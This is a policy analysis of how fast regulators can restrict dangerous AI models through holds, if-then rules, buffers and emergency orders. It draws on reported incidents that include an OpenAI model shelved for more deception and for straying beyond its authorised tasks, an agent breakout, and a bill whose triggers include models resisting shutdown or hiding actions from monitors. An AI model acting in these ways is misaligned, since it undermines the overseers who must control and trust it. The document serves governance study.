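A second opportunity for an emergency order came after the break-in, when one could have suspended similar tests until OpenAI understood the cause. In that case, W runs until the next incident. Nobody knew whether that was a day or a year away, which is a good reason for a short suspension.

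### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made the third decision itself, before the model had reached the public.

- **1 September:** OpenAI says that its Astra model has reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability, and that only trusted testers will get its strongest abilities at first.
- **3 September:** OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra.
- **28 September:** news breaks that the company has shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.
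- **17 November:** OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

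Deliberation was fast enough here because OpenAI controlled the release date. It could study the test results for as long as it liked, and each day it waited added a day to W for any harm from release. In effect, the company had imposed a default hold on itself. An outside body that first heard of the problem on 28 September would have been in a worse position. The panel could have put an order into effect on 6 October, perhaps in time, but the conference would not have finished until 2 December.

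A self-imposed hold lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic, both preparing to sell shares to the public, had to persuade investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe. OpenAI gave up a planned release while under these pressures, which is some evidence that internal standards can restrain a developer. But a company about to sell shares may also gain from looking careful, and that incentive could easily change.

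The two Astra decisions also show how little outsiders may be able to predict from a company's threshold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, with limits on access, two days after saying the model had crossed a threshold that the company called critical. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after that model failed tests of its behaviour. Both decisions may have been sensible, but a foreign official who read only that a model had reached the "critical" level could not have told whether to expect a ban, restricted access or an ordinary launch.

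The reported problems could still matter inside the company, because an agent that strays beyond its authorised tasks can do harm on the developer's own computers, as the July incident showed. A regulator would want to know whether OpenAI had also restricted its staff's use of GPT-6.1 Astra, and would want evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra no longer had the same faults. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have been enough time for an independent evaluation if someone had required one.

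### The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December

Cryptography protects web traffic, bank connections and software updates by relying on mathematical problems that attackers cannot solve in practice. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had each found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of this cryptography. Post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers, uses different mathematics, and the companies said the US standards for it do not share the weaknesses.

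- **28 July:** Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes new attacks, found with Claude Mythos Preview, on a proposed signature scheme and a simplified version of a common cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use.
- **Date withheld:** Anthropic and OpenAI separately find the more serious weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and tell the US government.
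- **30 November:** Anthropic publishes a theoretical attack on a type of post-quantum cryptography, which is unrelated to those weaknesses.
- **2 December:** the US National Security Agency (NSA) tells operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, and says AI companies have privately disclosed discoveries that affect systems in use.
- **3 December:** Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirms that the discovery is new and valid. The *Financial Times* reports the two companies' part in it.
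- **5 December:** the companies confirm that report.

In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say only that they made the discoveries "in recent months" and reported them promptly. They deliberately withheld the exact dates, so outsiders cannot calculate D or tell whether the US government spent a week or several months deciding what to say.

#### Which governments knew

| Government | What it did publicly | Private briefing |
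|---|---|---|
| United States | Issued its warning on 2 December | Yes, from the companies, date withheld |
| Britain | Confirmed the discovery on 3 December | Yes, from the NSA, date not given |
| Australia | Urged faster migration by 3 December | Not stated |
| Germany | Made its own call for stronger encryption on 3 December | Not stated |
| European Union | The Commission had said by 4 December that it shared the US concerns | Not stated |
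| Canada | Published guidance on 5 December | Not stated |

Britain appears to be the only other government that has confirmed a private briefing. Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's chief technology officer, said the centre had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Australian agencies were among those that called for faster migration (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Canada and Australia share intelligence closely with the United States, so they may well have known more than they said.

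The German and European reactions followed the American announcement. *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI* (Teraz.sk, 2026) reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency called for stronger data encryption because of concerns about AI development. German officials did not rule out shortening their deadlines for the change, according to *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026). Neither reaction is evidence of a private briefing.

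At least one private company was briefed. YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his firm had been "briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal". Cloudflare carries a large amount of the world's web traffic, which was a good reason to tell it early. Still, an American company seems to have learned more about the danger than most governments.

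Those governments then had to interpret conflicting signals. On 2 December, the NSA called for an immediate acceleration, while it and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic's unrelated paper two days earlier added to the confusion. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. In its guidance, the NSA told operators which older methods to remove but not which ones the discoveries affected, so an official with a small budget could not tell which systems to replace first.

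One reason to say so little was that a leak could help an attacker find the same weaknesses, and each additional government that knew the details would make a leak more likely. But governments could have prepared without knowing the method. The United States could have privately told them to start listing their vulnerable systems, which is roughly what it told everyone on 2 December. States that followed published research did have a more general warning, because Anthropic had shown four months earlier that its models could find new attacks on cryptography.

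#### Where the time will go

Deliberation seems to have been fast enough for the models themselves. The companies kept them unreleased, restricted access to the findings and added safeguards to their other models, so officials could consult as long as nobody else made the same discovery. A third company may soon do so, since two found weaknesses separately. The joint statement warns that "American labs are not the only research labs". An emergency order against Anthropic and OpenAI would not have stopped a rival elsewhere.

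For the systems that rely on the affected cryptography, compliance takes far longer than any decision. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies must protect their most important systems between 2030 and 2031, and have until 2035 for the rest. Britain wants its highest-priority systems changed by the end of 2030, about 49 months after the NSA's announcement. If the invented conference had first spent its full 65 days on the decision, the whole process would have taken about 4% longer.

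Faster compliance would save much more. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years to move their own systems but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Few governments could match that. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026) warns that updating encryption takes years and that some older equipment cannot be updated at all. Many smaller states also depend on foreign suppliers and would gain more from an early private warning than from a seat on an emergency panel.

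Some of the harm can no longer be prevented. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. If an attacker has already recorded a message and can eventually exploit one of the weaknesses, changing the system in 2027 or 2030 will not protect that message. For this harm, W ended before anyone had evidence of the weakness, so no decision could have helped.

### The four events compared

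| Event | First to have the evidence | Who decided | Evidence to measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A tester, reportedly Amazon | Commerce Department | About 3 days, if the tester found the bypass after release | Emergency power needed on the government's account, no measure needed on Anthropic's |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | No outside body in time | No outside measure during the attack | Emergency power too slow, though earlier rules for tests might have helped |
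| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI | Unknown, but before release | Deliberation fast enough |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | Anthropic and OpenAI | Both companies and the US government | Unknown for the warning, years for the repairs | Deliberation fast enough for the models, too late for recorded data |

Of the four events, only the June order may have needed an emergency power, and that depends on an account Anthropic disputes. Four events are too few to estimate what share of cases need one, and these are known only because someone made them public. A list like this omits dangerous faults that companies fixed quietly and thefts of weights that nobody noticed. Including the quiet fixes would make emergency powers look less necessary, while including the unnoticed thefts might make them look more necessary or simply too slow.

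The events are also mostly American. US companies built all the models, and officials in Washington made the main government decisions and could write to or telephone the developer the same day. A treaty body would have had to work through a national government, and none of the four events shows how long that takes. None of them involved biological weapons or the publication of a dangerous model's weights, two cases in which a late decision could do lasting harm.

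## Finding out whether scheduled review can be made fast enough

Much of the hurry may be avoidable. If a model is held back by default until a committee decides, a slow decision costs the developer money but exposes nobody to the model. Officials can also agree in advance which abilities are too dangerous and what a developer must do when a model has one. They can set thresholds low enough to leave themselves time to decide, test more often and vote by video link. Someone who accepts all this could see an emergency power as a workaround for a badly designed procedure and prefer to fix the procedure, especially since every member state would then keep its vote.

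The argument is strong for a model that a company is about to release, but much weaker for one that people are already using.

### Holding a model until someone has reviewed it

A strict default hold requires the developer to wait for approval, however long that takes. A weaker kind expires after a fixed number of days, and the developer may then release the model even if the reviewers are still working. A fixed hold is therefore enough only if it lasts longer than the decision time (D).

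Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary hold of the weaker kind. Under its terms, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide how capable a model must be to count as covered. That resembles a determination by a single official, but it has no binding effect, and the order states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement.

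A leaked draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Some people in the industry wanted 14, Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* reports. The length of the hold greatly affects who can use it. A METR evaluation takes one to two weeks in practice, so a 14-day hold could expire before anyone had made a decision. Thirty days would be enough for the invented panel of three from the first section, which needs 8 days, but not for the conference of states, which needs 65. Ninety days would have been enough for either.

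The order counts back from the release to partners, which can come long before general release. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview 63 days before the public got Fable 5. If a developer gave its partners a similar head start, the government could see a model about three months before the public did. But the White House's framework for carrying out the order seems to favor later submission. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Reviewers would then test nearly the same model that customers will get, but they would learn about its abilities later.

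The only public accounts of the unpublished framework come from people who attended briefings. They told Axios that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it defines neither term clearly. Officials from several agencies would share the review. Companies would keep the models in high-security environments, limit employees' access and log who used them. It was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. In September, a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) quoted one source's summary of the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". It also reported that companies had not been allowed to copy the final document and were working largely from memory.

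The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says this design could leave gaps if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Developers have had a strong reason to take part. On 26 June, two weeks after the export-control order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model generally on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the hold is voluntary "in name only". If so, it works because companies fear the consequences of refusing, and a later administration could easily remove that fear.

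China already has a mandatory hold. Since August 2023, according to Zhang and colleagues, companies have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before offering the public generative AI that could influence public opinion. The assessment mainly covers political content, discrimination and reliability, so it would need new tests to detect whether a model can help with weapons. Still, Chinese companies have remained within months of the frontier under this rule, which suggests that a mandatory hold need not stop an industry.

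A hold of constant length delays each model but does not slow the growth in capability. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a 65-day hold means customers use models with about two-thirds the time horizon of those they would otherwise have. Anthropic released a flagship model about every 45 days in 2026, so it would usually have one or two models on hold.

A less obvious drawback of a hold on release is that the company can also use the model internally while the public waits for it. The America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. A 65-day hold could double that lead unless the review ran alongside the weeks that staff already spend preparing a model for release. Lawmakers who impose a hold therefore also need stronger rules for internal use.

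### Deciding before the capability arrives

Officials need less time for each model if they have already decided what to do about any model with a given capability. Holden Karnofsky, in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, calls such a rule an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer must delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place. A company can adopt such a rule voluntarily, or a regulator can enforce one.

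Karnofsky's main example of an if-then commitment applies once a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it. People who disagree about how soon such a model will appear can still agree on the rule, because it requires little beyond testing if no such model appears.

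It is hard to find out whether a model can help untrained people make a biological or chemical weapon. Researchers can't responsibly run the ideal experiment, which would ask untrained people to make one and compare those who had the model's help with those who didn't. Volunteers can attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but this is expensive and slow. Most tests only check whether the model can answer questions about biology or chemistry, which is easier than guiding someone through the work.

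So a rule based on the quick test takes effect early but also catches harmless models, while one based on the laboratory study may take effect too late. Regulators could use both, suspending a release when the model scores high on the quick test and then using the study to decide whether to continue the suspension. Like an emergency determination, the suspension would be immediate, provisional and reviewed afterwards. But no official would have to order it, because all the members of the body that adopted the rule would have voted on it in advance.

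This works only if a tester can check the condition. The *FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, instead defines acceptable safeguards as those which ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That may be a sensible aim, but someone has to weigh the benefits against the risk for each model, which again requires time for deliberation.

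Companies can also weaken voluntary rules. Zhang and colleagues note that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, saying one company could not solve a collective problem alone. But OpenAI says it delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen safeguards. Both companies acted within their own rules, and no outsider could have made either decide differently.

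Zhang and colleagues therefore want China to make such policies compulsory. Chinese emergency law divides disaster management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In their proposal, developers would set thresholds and plan safeguards during prevention, then test their models at fixed intervals during monitoring. Most of the work would be finished before anything went wrong. But the response phase still includes suspending access to critically dangerous models, for the public and for the developer's own staff, so someone has to be able to order a suspension.

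### How low a threshold has to be

Officials can make up for a slow procedure by starting it earlier. Suppose that a measure of ability doubles every d months. While a body spends D months reaching a decision and putting it into effect, the measure multiplies by 2^(D/d). If models become dangerous at level L, the body has to start when they reach a lower level, T:

T = L / 2^(D/d)

The table uses the latest doubling time of 3.6 months and an invented danger level of 40 hours. The last column assumes one new flagship model every 16 days, the average for four leading developers in 2026.

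| Decision time | Buffer | Threshold | Flagships caught below the danger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 33 hours | 2 |
| 65 days (the invented conference) | 1.5-fold | 27 hours | 4 |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 13 hours | 11 |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 4 hours | 23 |
| 826 days (the Novichok listing) | 186-fold | 13 minutes | 52 |

The best public models reached 27 hours in November 2026. If 40 hours were the danger level, the conference would already have needed to start work. A body as slow as the one that listed the Novichok agents would need a threshold so low that it would cover models most people use without concern.

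The delay determines how many harmless models are caught. Leading models take D months to climb from the threshold to the danger level, and the threshold catches every flagship released in that time, though these are still below the danger level. The total also includes cheaper and open-weight models, which pass through the same range later.

How burdensome a buffer is depends on what happens to the models it catches. If every model above 4 hours needed permission for release, a tenfold buffer would delay about a year's worth of products. Zhang and colleagues describe a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI that avoids this by using two sets of thresholds. At a "yellow line", a developer adds protection and oversight. At a "red line", it may have to stop development or release. A treaty could put the yellow line at the buffered level and use it only to start deliberation.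 Reviewers would then have to run some tests on the 23 flagships, but only models at the red line would face restrictions.

#### What a jump does to the buffer

The formula assumes steady growth. By the highest estimate, Mythos Preview's time horizon was 87 hours, 5.2 times the 16.6 hours the trend predicted. A jump of that size would shrink a tenfold buffer to 1.9-fold, leaving officials who had counted on twelve months with only 3.4 months.

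Better elicitation has the same effect. When AISI raised the token limit on its hacking tests, the measured time horizon rose sevenfold, which would reduce the twelve months to less than two. If the jump and the larger token budget happened together, no time would be left. Either one alone would make a buffer sized for a six-month process too short.

If officials lowered the threshold to allow for the length of the process, elicitation gains and jumps between models, it would no longer separate dangerous models from ordinary ones. For a twelve-month process and a sevenfold elicitation gain, the 40-hour threshold falls to 34 minutes, a level the best models had passed by March 2025. Allowing for the jump as well reduces it to about six and a half minutes. Testing with large token budgets removes most of the elicitation gain from the calculation. A default hold deals with jumps because reviewers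 test the model itself, however far ahead of its predecessor it is.

The formula has two further problems. First, growth may speed up. If the doubling time fell to 2.4 months, a tenfold buffer would last eight months instead of twelve. Second, the formula needs a measure that doubles regularly, and nobody has one for how much AI helps with biological weapons. For that risk, a buffer can only mean choosing an easier test as the trigger, and nobody can calculate how much time this gains.

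#### A treaty with limits set years ahead

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that relies heavily on buffers. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors before starting. The drafters would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

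The draft treaty sets its ban below the level its drafters thought dangerous, partly to allow for better algorithms. They assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10^24 operations to train when the treaty began would take less than 10^22 after a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without approval. But progress has not always been steady. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2. Another such jump would shorten the wait to about 2.4 years. For this reason the draft also restricts research on better training methods, which is a much heavier burden than a computing limit.

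The buffer would cover many existing products. By mid-2025, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. People could keep using these models, but nobody could lawfully train another on that scale.

Scher and colleagues still include an emergency clause. If delay would create a security risk, the head of the treaty's technical body can change the limits immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Initially, only the United States and China would sit on that council, and each would have a veto. Other states could join its discussions by invitation. A state without a frontier developer would therefore have no vote under either the ordinary or the emergency procedure. Rules written in advance protect such a state's influence only if it can vote on them.

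### More frequent tests and faster votes

A buffer is useful only if someone tests whether models have passed the lowered threshold. If a model passes it the day after an annual test, nobody notices for a year, so in the worst case the full interval between tests is added to D. With annual tests and a 65-day decision, the buffer has to be about 15-fold. Quarterly tests reduce it to 2.7-fold. If reviewers test every flagship model and a developer releases one every 56 days, OpenAI's median interval in 2026, it falls to 2.2-fold.

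Reviews can also follow the stages of a model's development. Zhang and colleagues explain that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers run lighter tests at "trigger points", which can depend on training computation, the stage of development or the number of users. Tying a test to a new checkpoint means it takes place when the model has changed, rather than on a fixed date that may be months later.

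The conference could also be faster without taking away anyone's vote. In the revised procedure shown in the table, a standing laboratory tests the model in two weeks, the upper end of METR's usual range. Members vote remotely at three days' notice and still have five days to deliberate. Developers prepare their shutdown procedures in advance.

| Stage | Original conference | Remote conference | If-then rule | Panel of three |
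|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | 21 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Convening | 30 days | 3 days | – | 1 day |
| Deciding | 5 days | 5 days | – | 1 day |
| Notifying | 2 days | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| Complying | 7 days | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| **Total** | **65 days** | **25 days** | **17 days** | **8 days** |

In this invented example, the emergency panel's order takes effect nine days before the if-then rule only because the panel acts after three days of evidence instead of fourteen. If the rule also acted on a three-day preliminary test, it would take effect in six days, two days before the panel's order. So much of the debate over a power to act at once should be about how much evidence justifies a temporary restriction. A full conference can settle that question beforehand.

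Remote voting spares small governments a trip, but three days' notice is very little for a ministry with one official who follows AI. If silence counts as consent, such a state would often lose its influence without having decided anything. The treaty could require a minimum number of votes from states without frontier developers, and the laboratory could send every member a short summary of its results before voting opens.

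### Four situations compared

The comparison now has to include the improved procedures. The table assumes that a treaty or national law has adopted all of them.

| Situation | Available time (W) | Best ordinary measure | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| New release of a hosted model | As long as the hold lasts | Strict default hold | Abilities that reviewers miss |
| Hosted model already in use | Possibly only days | If-then rule | Dangers that no rule describes |
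| Model used only inside its developer | Hours to months | Checks during development, automatic stops | Harm within hours, theft, evidence that nobody reports |
| Weights about to be published | As long as the hold lasts | Strict default hold | Developers outside the law, gains after publication |

#### A new release

Under a strict hold, even the original 65-day conference is fast enough, so an emergency power would add nothing. If lawmakers prefer a fixed hold, they can let reviewers extend it when a test raises a specific concern. Under the American 30-day limit, a 35-day extension would have given the conference enough time.

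The hold cannot correct a mistaken approval. If a model is still dangerous after reviewers have cleared it and customers have it, that case falls under the next situation.

#### A model already in use

A buffer helps when capabilities grow gradually, but not when someone discovers overnight how to get past a model's safeguards. The US government believed this had happened before its June order. The remote conference needs 25 days, which is too slow if an attacker could use the discovery within a week.

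An if-then rule could be fast enough for the kinds of danger its drafters anticipated. For example, a regulator could require a developer to restrict a model as soon as two laboratories had confirmed a bypass above a stated level of severity. But some dangers will not fit any rule written in advance, and then a person has to judge whether the evidence justifies a restriction. This is the clearest gap in scheduled review, because only a small body can make that judgment in time if W is shorter than 25 days.

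American drug law has a similar exception. Its default hold is strict, since companies may not sell a new drug until the regulator approves it. But the health secretary can immediately suspend an existing approval if the drug is an imminent hazard, as happened in 1977 with phenformin, a diabetes drug. Requiring approval before sale made such orders rare, but the power to issue them was still useful.

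The AI Kill Switch Act, the bipartisan bill on emergency shutdowns, would fill only part of this gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a deployed model that causes catastrophic harm, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing. Officials would therefore have to wait for a first catastrophe before they could act to prevent another. The bill would still help companies comply faster, because it would require the largest developers to maintain the technical means to shut their models down.

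#### A model used only inside its developer

A hold on release does nothing about dangers that arise before release, and the American framework reaches them late because it gives preference to nearly finished models. The 2025 draft treaty would intervene earliest. Inspectors would approve large training runs before they began, examine checkpoints during training and pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities. Few developers would accept that much access today.

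The value of an emergency power depends on the danger. It would be too slow to stop a breakout like the one in July. If models are speeding up research on their successors, the change takes months, so evaluators inside the company could report to a scheduled review at each new checkpoint. An emergency order would be most useful for suspending similar work after a first incident.

In all these cases, outsiders first have to learn of the danger. California gives large developers 24 hours to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and the EU's code allows two to five days for the most serious cases. These deadlines apply to incidents, so they may not cover a worrying test result on an internal model. According to Axios, the final American framework had no process for companies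 to report publicly on incidents before release. Neither a conference nor a panel can act on evidence that stays inside the company, so a duty to report dangerous test results would help both.

#### Weights about to be published

A strict hold matters most in this case because a decision made after publication is useless. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after it began hosting the model. Without a hold, the remote conference would have decided 13 days after publication and the panel four days before it. An emergency power can therefore substitute for a missing hold. But a legislature willing to create that power could usually pass the hold instead, which would stop publication even if nobody had yet noticed a danger. The emergency power is the better choice mainly where officials already have it under current law.

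Even with a hold, no finite buffer is sure to cover later improvements to the published model. Reviewers would have to either accept some risk or forbid publication of models well below the danger level, and forbidding them would heavily burden researchers and small companies.

The larger problem is that many developers of strong open models are beyond the reach of the governments that worry about them. The American framework excludes open models, although Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials told companies in August they were considering including them. Including them would not bind Chinese laboratories. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The US government had earlier considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed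 the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

A state without a frontier developer could impose similar conditions on hosting companies in its territory. That would reduce ordinary misuse at home, but an attacker abroad could still download the weights. Neither faster voting nor emergency powers would help against a developer outside the authority of both bodies.

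## Weighing the costs of an emergency power

An emergency power could fill one clear gap in scheduled review, which is the case where a hosted model turns out to be dangerous after customers already have it. Whether a legislature should create this power also depends on how often officials would use it wrongly and how much harm each mistake would do.

### Errors on both sides

When officials act too late, the harm falls on the model's victims. It is worst when it cannot be reversed, as with a released pathogen. Granting an emergency power does not ensure that officials will act in time, because they may hesitate to use it, as they did during the 2014 Ebola outbreak.

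When officials wrongly issue an order, the developer loses income and its customers lose a service. Some of these orders would be honest mistakes, since a model can do well on a test of dangerous ability without being much use to an attacker. Others would be political, such as an order meant to punish a company that had criticised the government or to help its rival. The threat of an order may be enough to make a company give way, so a count of wrongful orders would miss some of the misuse.

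A shutdown can cause damage beyond the developer. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, a commentary opposing a bill now before Congress, points out that AI agents are becoming part of banking, power grids and water systems. A shutdown disrupts these systems less if officials can target it precisely. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that a network operator can block one address or many, and that a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole site. Yet the June order against Anthropic, which targeted only foreign users, led to a worldwide shutdown.

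A wrongful order may also stay in force for years, because officials find temporary restrictions hard to lift, as with the fentanyl ban.

### A simple test

An emergency power is worth having if

p × H > n × C

Here p is the yearly chance of a case that only the emergency power can catch, and H is the harm an order would prevent in that case. On the other side of the comparison, n is the expected number of wrongful orders a year and C is the cost of each.

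The definition of p excludes cases that a default hold or an if-then rule would catch, cases in which even an emergency order comes too late, and cases in which officials have the power but do not use it. H excludes any harm an attacker could still do with another company's model, and is net of the disruption that a justified order causes.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a case that only the emergency power can catch, and that an order would then avert $30 billion in harm. Suppose also that officials issue one wrongful order every two years, and that each lasts 18 days, as long as the June order did. If a shutdown costs the developer and its customers $40 million a day, each wrongful order costs $720 million. The expected benefit is $600 million a year and the expected cost is $360 million, so the power is worth having. The table changes one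 input at a time.

| What changes | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $600 million | $360 million | Yes |
| Ordinary rules catch half the cases | $300 million | $360 million | No |
| Attackers can use a rival's model, so an order averts only $10 billion | $200 million | $360 million | No |
| Officials issue one wrongful order a year | $600 million | $720 million | No |
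| Wrongful orders last 90 days | $600 million | $1.8 billion | No |
| A review ends wrongful orders after 7 days | $600 million | $140 million | Yes |
| An order averts $300 billion | $6 billion | $360 million | Yes |

The answer is easily reversed, either by halving the chance of a suitable case or by doubling the number of wrongful orders. Lawmakers have little control over the first and only some over the second, but they can directly control how long a wrongful order lasts. With the original numbers, the power stops being worthwhile once wrongful orders last more than 30 days, so it would be much easier to justify if the law made every order expire after two weeks unless a reviewer confirmed it.

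Estimates of H, the size of the harm, vary the most. Someone who thinks AI might cause a pandemic will put H in the trillions, and then almost any power passes the test, even if officials often misuse it. Someone who mainly expects costly hacking will want much stricter limits. The arithmetic cannot settle this disagreement. But because a large enough imagined disaster would justify any power, supporters should have to describe the particular case they have in mind and explain why no less burdensome measure would catch it.

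The other inputs are hard to estimate from experience. The June order is evidence for a higher p if the US government was right about the danger behind it, and for a higher n if Anthropic was right, but one disputed case in one year is not enough to estimate either.

### How sure officials should be

The same reasoning can be applied to a single order. If q is the probability that the danger is real, a temporary order is worthwhile when

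q > C / (C + H)

With the original numbers, officials should act if they think there is more than a 2.3% chance that the danger is real. If the possible harm is only $1 billion, they should wait until the chance is above 42%. A law that requires the same certainty for every danger will therefore require too much for the worst dangers or too little for the rest.

Few people would accept a 2.3% standard in practice. If officials always acted at exactly that probability, they would issue about 42 wrongful orders for every correct one. The expected costs and benefits would balance, but companies would fight every order in court and the public would stop believing the warnings. The formula also treats the cost of a mistake as fixed, although a narrower order would reduce it. If officials suspended only the model's hacking-related uses, at $2 million a day instead of $40 million, the standard for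 a $1 billion harm would fall from 42% to about 3.5%. They could then act on fairly weak evidence and save a full shutdown for stronger evidence.

### The proposals of 2026

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced this bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in at Hugging Face. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The sponsors describe the target as a system that "can cause" catastrophic harm, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The wording in U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is different. The Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred, outside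 structured testing. Any of four things counts:

- the model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- the model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- the model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires anyone to suffer harm, so officials would not have to wait for a catastrophe, as press accounts of the bill suggest. But the trigger is too narrow, because a test result showing that a model could help make a weapon would not be enough without an incident. It is also too broad, because an agent that hid a trivial action from a monitor would qualify, although the Secretary's response would have to be proportionate.

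The bill is also slower than it looks, because the Secretary can act immediately after learning of an incident, but the company has 15 days to report it. If attackers need only a week, the reporting deadline matters more than the speed of the order.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and an unanswered request counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule and no expiry date for the order. In the invented example, a wrongful order would cost $280 million if the Secretary withdrew it on the seventh day, and $3.6 billion if a court lifted it on the ninetieth.

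#### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

Anthropic proposed on 10 June, two days before the government's order against it, that officials should be able to block dangerous models. *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests that an agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if its outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the developer or evaluator found that a model in use posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

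The framework offers several ways to restrain the agency. One is to make it go to court for every remedy. Provisional orders would be available for imminent catastrophes, but they would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. Another is to bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. That would guard against a hostile official, but if the evaluator missed a danger, it would also stop the agency from acting on good evidence from an intelligence service or a customer.

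In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its draft bill, which would allow a model to be suspended only for an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. According to The News International, the threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a threat would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other department, agency or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. American judges can issue temporary orders within days and sometimes hours, so the harder part would be proving that a threat is imminent when the only evidence is a test.

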